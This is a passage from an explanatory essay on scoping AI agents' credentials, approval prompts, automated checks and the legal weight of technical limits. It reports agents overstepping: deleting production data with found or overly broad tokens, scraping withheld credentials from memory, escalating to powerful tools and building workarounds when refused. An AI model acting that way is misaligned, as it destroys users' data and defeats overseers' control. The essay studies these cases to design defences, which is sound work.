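Organisations can use several designs to follow the National Cyber Security Centre's advice to limit their agents' access. Each would have stopped only some of the earlier episodes. Some designs also change the legal position, because a limit built into a token may count as a gate, whereas American courts haven't settled whether an instruction does.

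### What each design would have stopped

A company can put production and staging in different accounts at its cloud provider, so that a login for one doesn't work in the other. If Grigorev had built his new website in a separate account and given the agent only that account's login, "terraform destroy" could not have deleted the course platform, even if the state file listed it. Replit's later split of its databases works on the same principle. Separate accounts don't help when the work is in production, as it was for Kiro. They also fail if somebody leaves a production login among the staging files. This could have happened at PocketOS even with separate accounts, because a token for managing its web addresses would probably have been a production token.

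**Tokens limited by operation and environment.** The person who creates such a token chooses which operations it allows and in which environments, and the service checks every request against those limits. PocketOS did not have a token like this. An administrator can limit an AWS role similarly. A role that let Kiro change Cost Explorer's settings but not delete the Cost Explorer environment would have blocked the reported plan to delete and recreate it. The GitHub episode would probably still have happened, because developers' tokens ordinarily allow opening pull requests.

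**Short-lived credentials.** *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) recommends that agents hold no long-lived secrets and instead get a credential for each operation from a separate service. For example, an agent might request write access to the staging store and receive a token that works for fifteen minutes. A copy left in a log or script soon stops working. Ben's two-year-old token would have expired long before Ana's agent found it, and Crane's probably would have too. Expiry doesn't stop an agent from immediately misusing access somebody has just given it, which is closer to what happened at Replit, Amazon and DataTalks.Club.

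An agent can have its own account instead of running under an engineer's. Anthropic's Claude Tag, an agent for Slack released in June 2026, works this way in shared channels. According to Tenable's *Understanding Claude Tag’s access model in Slack* (2026), an administrator assembles a set of credentials for a channel, and the agent uses them no matter who is asking. On GitHub, its changes appear under the Claude app's name. If the agent in Anthropic's Slack episode had been set up this way, with no personal tokens within reach, it could not have posted as its user.

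Under this arrangement, if an administrator attaches a bundle to a public channel, anyone who joins the channel can direct an agent that may have more access than they do. For some services, such as Google Drive, the bundle also reuses the login of the administrator who connected it, so the agent again inherits some of that person's rights. Tenable, which sells security products and works with Anthropic, recommends separate logins for each user where the job allows it.

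Secrets can be kept out of the agent's reach by a small program running elsewhere, which receives the agent's request, adds the password and passes the request on. The agent can then use the database without seeing the password. If every secret at PocketOS had been behind a program like this, the agent would have found no token to send. The program has to be properly separate from the agent, because early versions of Mythos Preview searched the memory of running programs and took credentials that Anthropic had withheld from the model.

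A delay before data is permanently erased wouldn't have stopped any of the deletions, but it would have let Crane and Grigorev undo theirs without waiting for the host's staff to find a copy. Requiring a second person's approval might have stopped those two deletions, if the request had listed what would be deleted. The approver needs a login the agent can't reach. Otherwise, an agent holding a colleague's token could approve its own request.

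None of these designs addresses the main failure in Anthropic's January hacking exercise, which was that the network lacked a limit that should have kept the model from reaching an outside organisation.

### Thirty-six combinations

An invented example shows how much a token's scope matters. Suppose the storage service at Ana's ticket company offers 12 operations, such as listing files, uploading a file and deleting a whole store, and 3 of the 12 destroy data. Each operation is available in development, staging and production, which makes 36 combinations. To repair the image upload in staging, the agent has to list files and upload one there, so it needs 2 of the 36.

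| Token | Combinations it opens | Beyond the task | In production | Destructive, in production |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 36 | 34 | 12 | 3 |
| All operations, staging only | 12 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Two operations, all environments | 6 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Two operations, staging only | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With the full token, about 94% of what the agent could do is unrelated to its task. The staging-only token still allows ten combinations the agent doesn't need, but the worst it can do is wreck the trial copy. The token that allows two operations in every environment looks narrower, yet Ana might reasonably fear it more, since an agent that mistakes one environment for another could put a test picture in front of customers. Even the narrowest token lets the agent upload the wrong image to staging any number of times.

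Counting combinations gives reading a test file the same weight as deleting the production store. In *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, Noyan (2026) instead weighted 15 permissions by risk at an invented company with six departments. Limiting each agent to its department's permissions removed only 27.9% of the weighted exposure. Adding a small language model that predicted which permissions each task needed raised the reduction to 84.4%.

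That is a strong argument for setting limits by task, but on 21% of the test tasks the model withheld at least one permission the task required. That is more than twice the failure rate Noyan had set in advance as acceptable for real use. The exposure figure also overstates the benefit, because it counts permissions withheld by mistake as exposure removed.

### The PocketOS call with a domains-only token

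Suppose Railway had offered a token that could only add and remove web addresses, and Crane had stored one in the same file. The agent finds it and sends the same "volumeDelete" command. Railway confirms that the token is genuine and belongs to Crane, but returns an error because the token doesn't cover volumes, so the bookings and their backups are still there.

The agent could still have used the token to remove one of PocketOS's web addresses. That would have inconvenienced a rental firm on a Friday afternoon, but Crane could have added the address again.

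The agent would then have an error message and an unfinished task, the same situation that led to the original problem. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) studied what agents do next in 544 simulated tasks. Each task offered three ordinary tools and three needlessly powerful ones, any of which could do the job. Six of the eleven models turned to a powerful tool too early in more than 30% of cases. Models did this more often after a tool failed, even though the failures were temporary and unrelated to permissions. GPT-5.2 chose a powerful tool 5 times as its first move, 13 times after trying one ordinary tool and 35 times after trying two. It was still among the three models that turned to powerful tools too early least often, all in under 10% of cases overall.

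Agents also rarely give up. *Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve combinations of model and coding agent under strict limits on network access, file changes and administrator rights. On tasks that remained solvable, the share of runs that failed by stopping early rose only from 2.4% to 2.7%. In 200 restricted runs by one agent that the researchers read, nearly all the extra cost came from building workarounds. Most of these were legitimate, such as compiling a tool from source when the agent couldn't download it. Still, an agent that persistent probably wouldn't have stopped at Railway's first refusal.

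The domains-only token would therefore have protected the database from the first attempt, but what happened next would have depended on the other secrets in the files. This is a real objection to relying on narrow tokens. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (Dhuri, 2026), the agent OpenCode, running a DeepSeek model, used an access token it found in the project in all five runs without written rules. The test setup had also mistakenly left API keys from four AI companies in every agent's environment, and one run printed all of them. A busy company has probably overlooked more keys than this experiment on credentials did.

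Giving credentials short lifetimes is a better remedy for stray secrets than searching for them, because a search won't find them all, and a forgotten token will expire on its own.

### Can approval take the place of a narrow token?

Many deployers leave the agent's access broad and ask a person to approve its actions. Anthropic first reported that Claude Code users accept 93% of permission prompts, and by August 2026 it put the figure at 97%. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts switched off. Most requests are harmless, so a high acceptance rate doesn't prove carelessness. How people respond to the harmful ones matters more.

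Anthropic had a research company recruit 1,053 paid testers and replace one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session but about 5% after fifty or more prompts. Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers had little to lose in a practice environment, so an engineer responsible for real customer records might refuse more often. But the practice setting is hard to accept as an explanation for the decline over a session, and a real working day can be much longer than the test sessions.

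The automated check makes mistakes too. In Anthropic's earlier test, it blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions but let through 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had overstepped. In most of the misses the company examined, the check identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. A request to "clean up the PR", for instance, doesn't mention overwriting the project's history.

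The check did much worse in an outside test. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports that it missed 81% of risky actions across 128 scenarios, partly because agents made changes by editing project files, which the check doesn't review. The scenarios were deliberately ambiguous, so the figure is a poor guide to ordinary work, but ambiguity about permission also caused much of the trouble in the real episodes.

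People may do better with fewer, larger decisions. Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans the agent proposed, compared with 3% of individual requests. Some presumably disliked the plan, but they had read it. Grigorev's habit of reviewing the complete Terraform plan has the same advantage.

For high-stakes changes to production, Anthropic still recommends reviewing the agent's actions by hand. One of its examples suggests also limiting the permissions of the agent's login. An employee asked for read-only access to billing, and the agent tried to assign a role with full control of the cloud account. The automated check blocked it. If the agent's login had lacked permission to assign administrator roles, nobody would have had to rely on the check.

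### When the limits get in the way

A token can only be as narrow as the service allows. OAuth, the common standard for letting one program use another on a person's behalf, typically grants permission for a whole kind of operation. In *PAuth*, Sharma, Jiang and colleagues give the example of a user whose task is to send $100 to Bob, but who has to grant permission to transfer money in general. They propose that submitting a task should authorize only the operations it implies. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* warns, however, that a request in ordinary language can be ambiguous, and that a manipulated prompt may ask for more than the user intended.

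Some tasks have no single narrowest set of permissions. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) examined the permissions that Google and Microsoft publish for their online services. For about 30% to 33% of tasks on Microsoft's Graph interface and 3.2% of those on Google's, several permission sets were equally minimal, but each allowed different operations. An administrator then has to decide which unneeded access is least dangerous.

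A company that can only get a token with broad permissions can put its own filter in front of the service. Dhuri tested one that blocked requests to forbidden addresses and contained no language model that an agent could persuade. Agents made 11 forbidden requests across 5 of 90 steps, and the filter blocked them all. The services were small mock-ups, so the test doesn't show how hard such a filter is to maintain. The filter checked where requests went but not whose token they carried, so a token OpenCode had found still reached the service through a permitted address.

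The loss of usefulness is easier to measure. Davidovich and colleagues tested twelve agents on 89 tasks. Under the strictest limits, every agent solved fewer tasks, by 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points, and costs rose by 16% to 167%. Seven tasks became impossible because they required something the limits forbade. Without those tasks, the losses ranged from 2.4 to 13.5 points.

Those drawbacks are substantial, but they mostly affected particular tasks. On the 50 tasks whose standard solution still worked under the limits, success hardly changed. A deployer can therefore run known solutions under the planned limits first, see which ones fail, and grant exceptions for those tasks. The study didn't test narrow cloud tokens, so it is weaker evidence about them. Its limits also left the files readable, so an agent could have found any password stored in them.

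A harder problem is that nobody can list in advance what an agent will need. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a February 2026 draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Booth, Fisher and colleagues asked how to establish least privilege when an agent's actions "might not be fully predictable when deployed". They also asked how to tell agents from people in access systems, how to link an agent to the person it acts for, and how to keep tamper-proof records of its actions.

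Galluzzo (2026) reports in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* that the paper drew more than 600 formal responses. NIST eventually wants to publish a practical guide with worked examples. In November, NIST summarized the comments on its *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* page and was still asking for more. It had also begun to call the agents "SI agents", for Super Intelligence.

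Letting the agent choose its own permissions doesn't solve the problem. *Do Coding Agents Understand Least-Privilege Authorization?* introduced a test in which models had to work out which file permissions each of 120 tasks needed. According to *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026), leading models withheld access that tasks needed and granted access that they didn't need.

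It seems better to start with narrow access and widen it for one action at a time. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* argues that a useful agent needs authority that can change as it works. Anthropic has said it plans to let Claude Tag users approve a single sensitive action without permanently giving the agent more access. If Ana's agent needed a third combination, it would ask for that one. People would again have to approve requests, but far fewer of them, and a request to delete something in production would stand out. But if the starting scope is too narrow, Ana will get so many requests that she soon approves them without reading them.

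### From an instruction to a gate

Ana can keep an agent out of production by telling it to stay in staging or by giving it a token that works only there. Her choice may also affect how the law treats any later access to production. With a narrow token, anyone who reaches production must have bypassed a technical block, which looks like exceeding authorized access. If the token is broad and only an instruction rules out production, the same act looks like Van Buren's misuse of access he already had, and blame shifts towards whoever granted the broad access. This argument is largely right for human contractors but needs some qualification, especially when a found credential is involved.

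In engineering terms, a narrow scope turns an instruction into an enforced limit. Instructions alone influence agents, but unreliably. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues, 2026) repeated the 544 simulated tasks with labels showing how powerful each tool was and an instruction to prefer the least powerful. In the most successful combination, the share of tasks completed without a needlessly powerful tool rose from 18.8% to 51.1%. That is a large improvement for a few lines of text, but almost half the tasks were still either unfinished or completed with a needlessly powerful tool.

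A scope also applies where nobody thought to give an instruction. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) found that when tasks were underspecified, agents crossed at least one boundary in 55.8% to 67.8% of runs.

The legal side of the claim is less certain. If the service itself rejects production requests, a court needn't decide whether an instruction alone would have been enough. But a server may also reject a request because a token expired or somebody mistyped a password, which doesn't show that anyone decided to keep the user out. A limit that someone chose for a reason, and preferably wrote down, is much better evidence of what the owner permitted than an unexplained error.

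Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, criticises common agent software for treating access to a tool as authorization to use it. An agent may need a payment tool to issue refunds, but having the tool doesn't authorize every payment the agent could make. *The Vulnerability With No CVE* (2026) treats this gap between what a coding agent is told to do and what it has the power to do as a security weakness in itself, which a company should record as an open issue until someone fixes it.

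Getting around a token's narrow scope by other means looks like exceeding access, though the narrow scope alone doesn't settle whether it is. Suppose a human contractor's token works only in staging. The service refuses his request to production, so he uses Ben's token and gets in. Whether he had authorization still depends on whether a token authorizes anyone who holds it or only the person it was meant for. If Ben's token had also been limited to staging, the contractor couldn't have used it to get in, and the question wouldn't arise.

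After the refusal, the contractor can hardly claim that he thought his login covered production. In America this helps to show that he intended the unauthorized access, and in Britain, where he is guilty only if he knew he lacked consent, it could decide the case.

When an agent is refused access, the refusal arrives as a line of text in a prompt that perhaps no person ever reads, so it can't show what Ana knew. But suppose she receives a weekly report from the company's records showing that production refused her agent's token and accepted Ben's a minute later. If she reads it, changes nothing and sets the agent to work again, a prosecutor has a much better argument that she knew what would happen. Giving agents their own identities makes such reports possible, because otherwise the records may show only Ana and Ben.

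The other half of the argument, about broad scopes, works well when the party using the access was given it, as when Replit connected its agent to the live database and Amazon's engineers let Kiro use their role. It works badly for PocketOS, because the breadth of Crane's token is no evidence that anyone else was allowed to use it. A broad scope also doesn't protect someone who destroys data on purpose, as in Michael Thomas's case, or someone in Britain who knowingly ignores the owner's clear instruction.

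In a negligence claim, some of the blame should then move to whoever granted the access. If Ana's company issues a token for 36 combinations when the job needs 2, a customer who loses data can ask why the agent had the other 34. That question is less damaging to the company if the service offered no narrower token. Crane could have stored his token more carefully, but he couldn't have gotten one limited to domains, so Railway would have to explain part of why the agent had so much access.

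The company that made the agent is still responsible for a product that searches for tokens. If the party that granted too much access also lost its own data, as PocketOS did, its mistake would mostly reduce the damages it can recover.

Narrow scopes could also make ordinary shortcuts by human engineers look more criminal than they are. In a company with hundreds of tightly limited tokens, people will be refused access every day, and some teams will keep a shared token to get around this. An engineer who uses it has literally bypassed an access control. But if the team openly tolerates this, he still has permission. A company that wants courts to treat its scopes as real limits would therefore have to stop tolerating the practice and give engineers a quick way to request the access they need.
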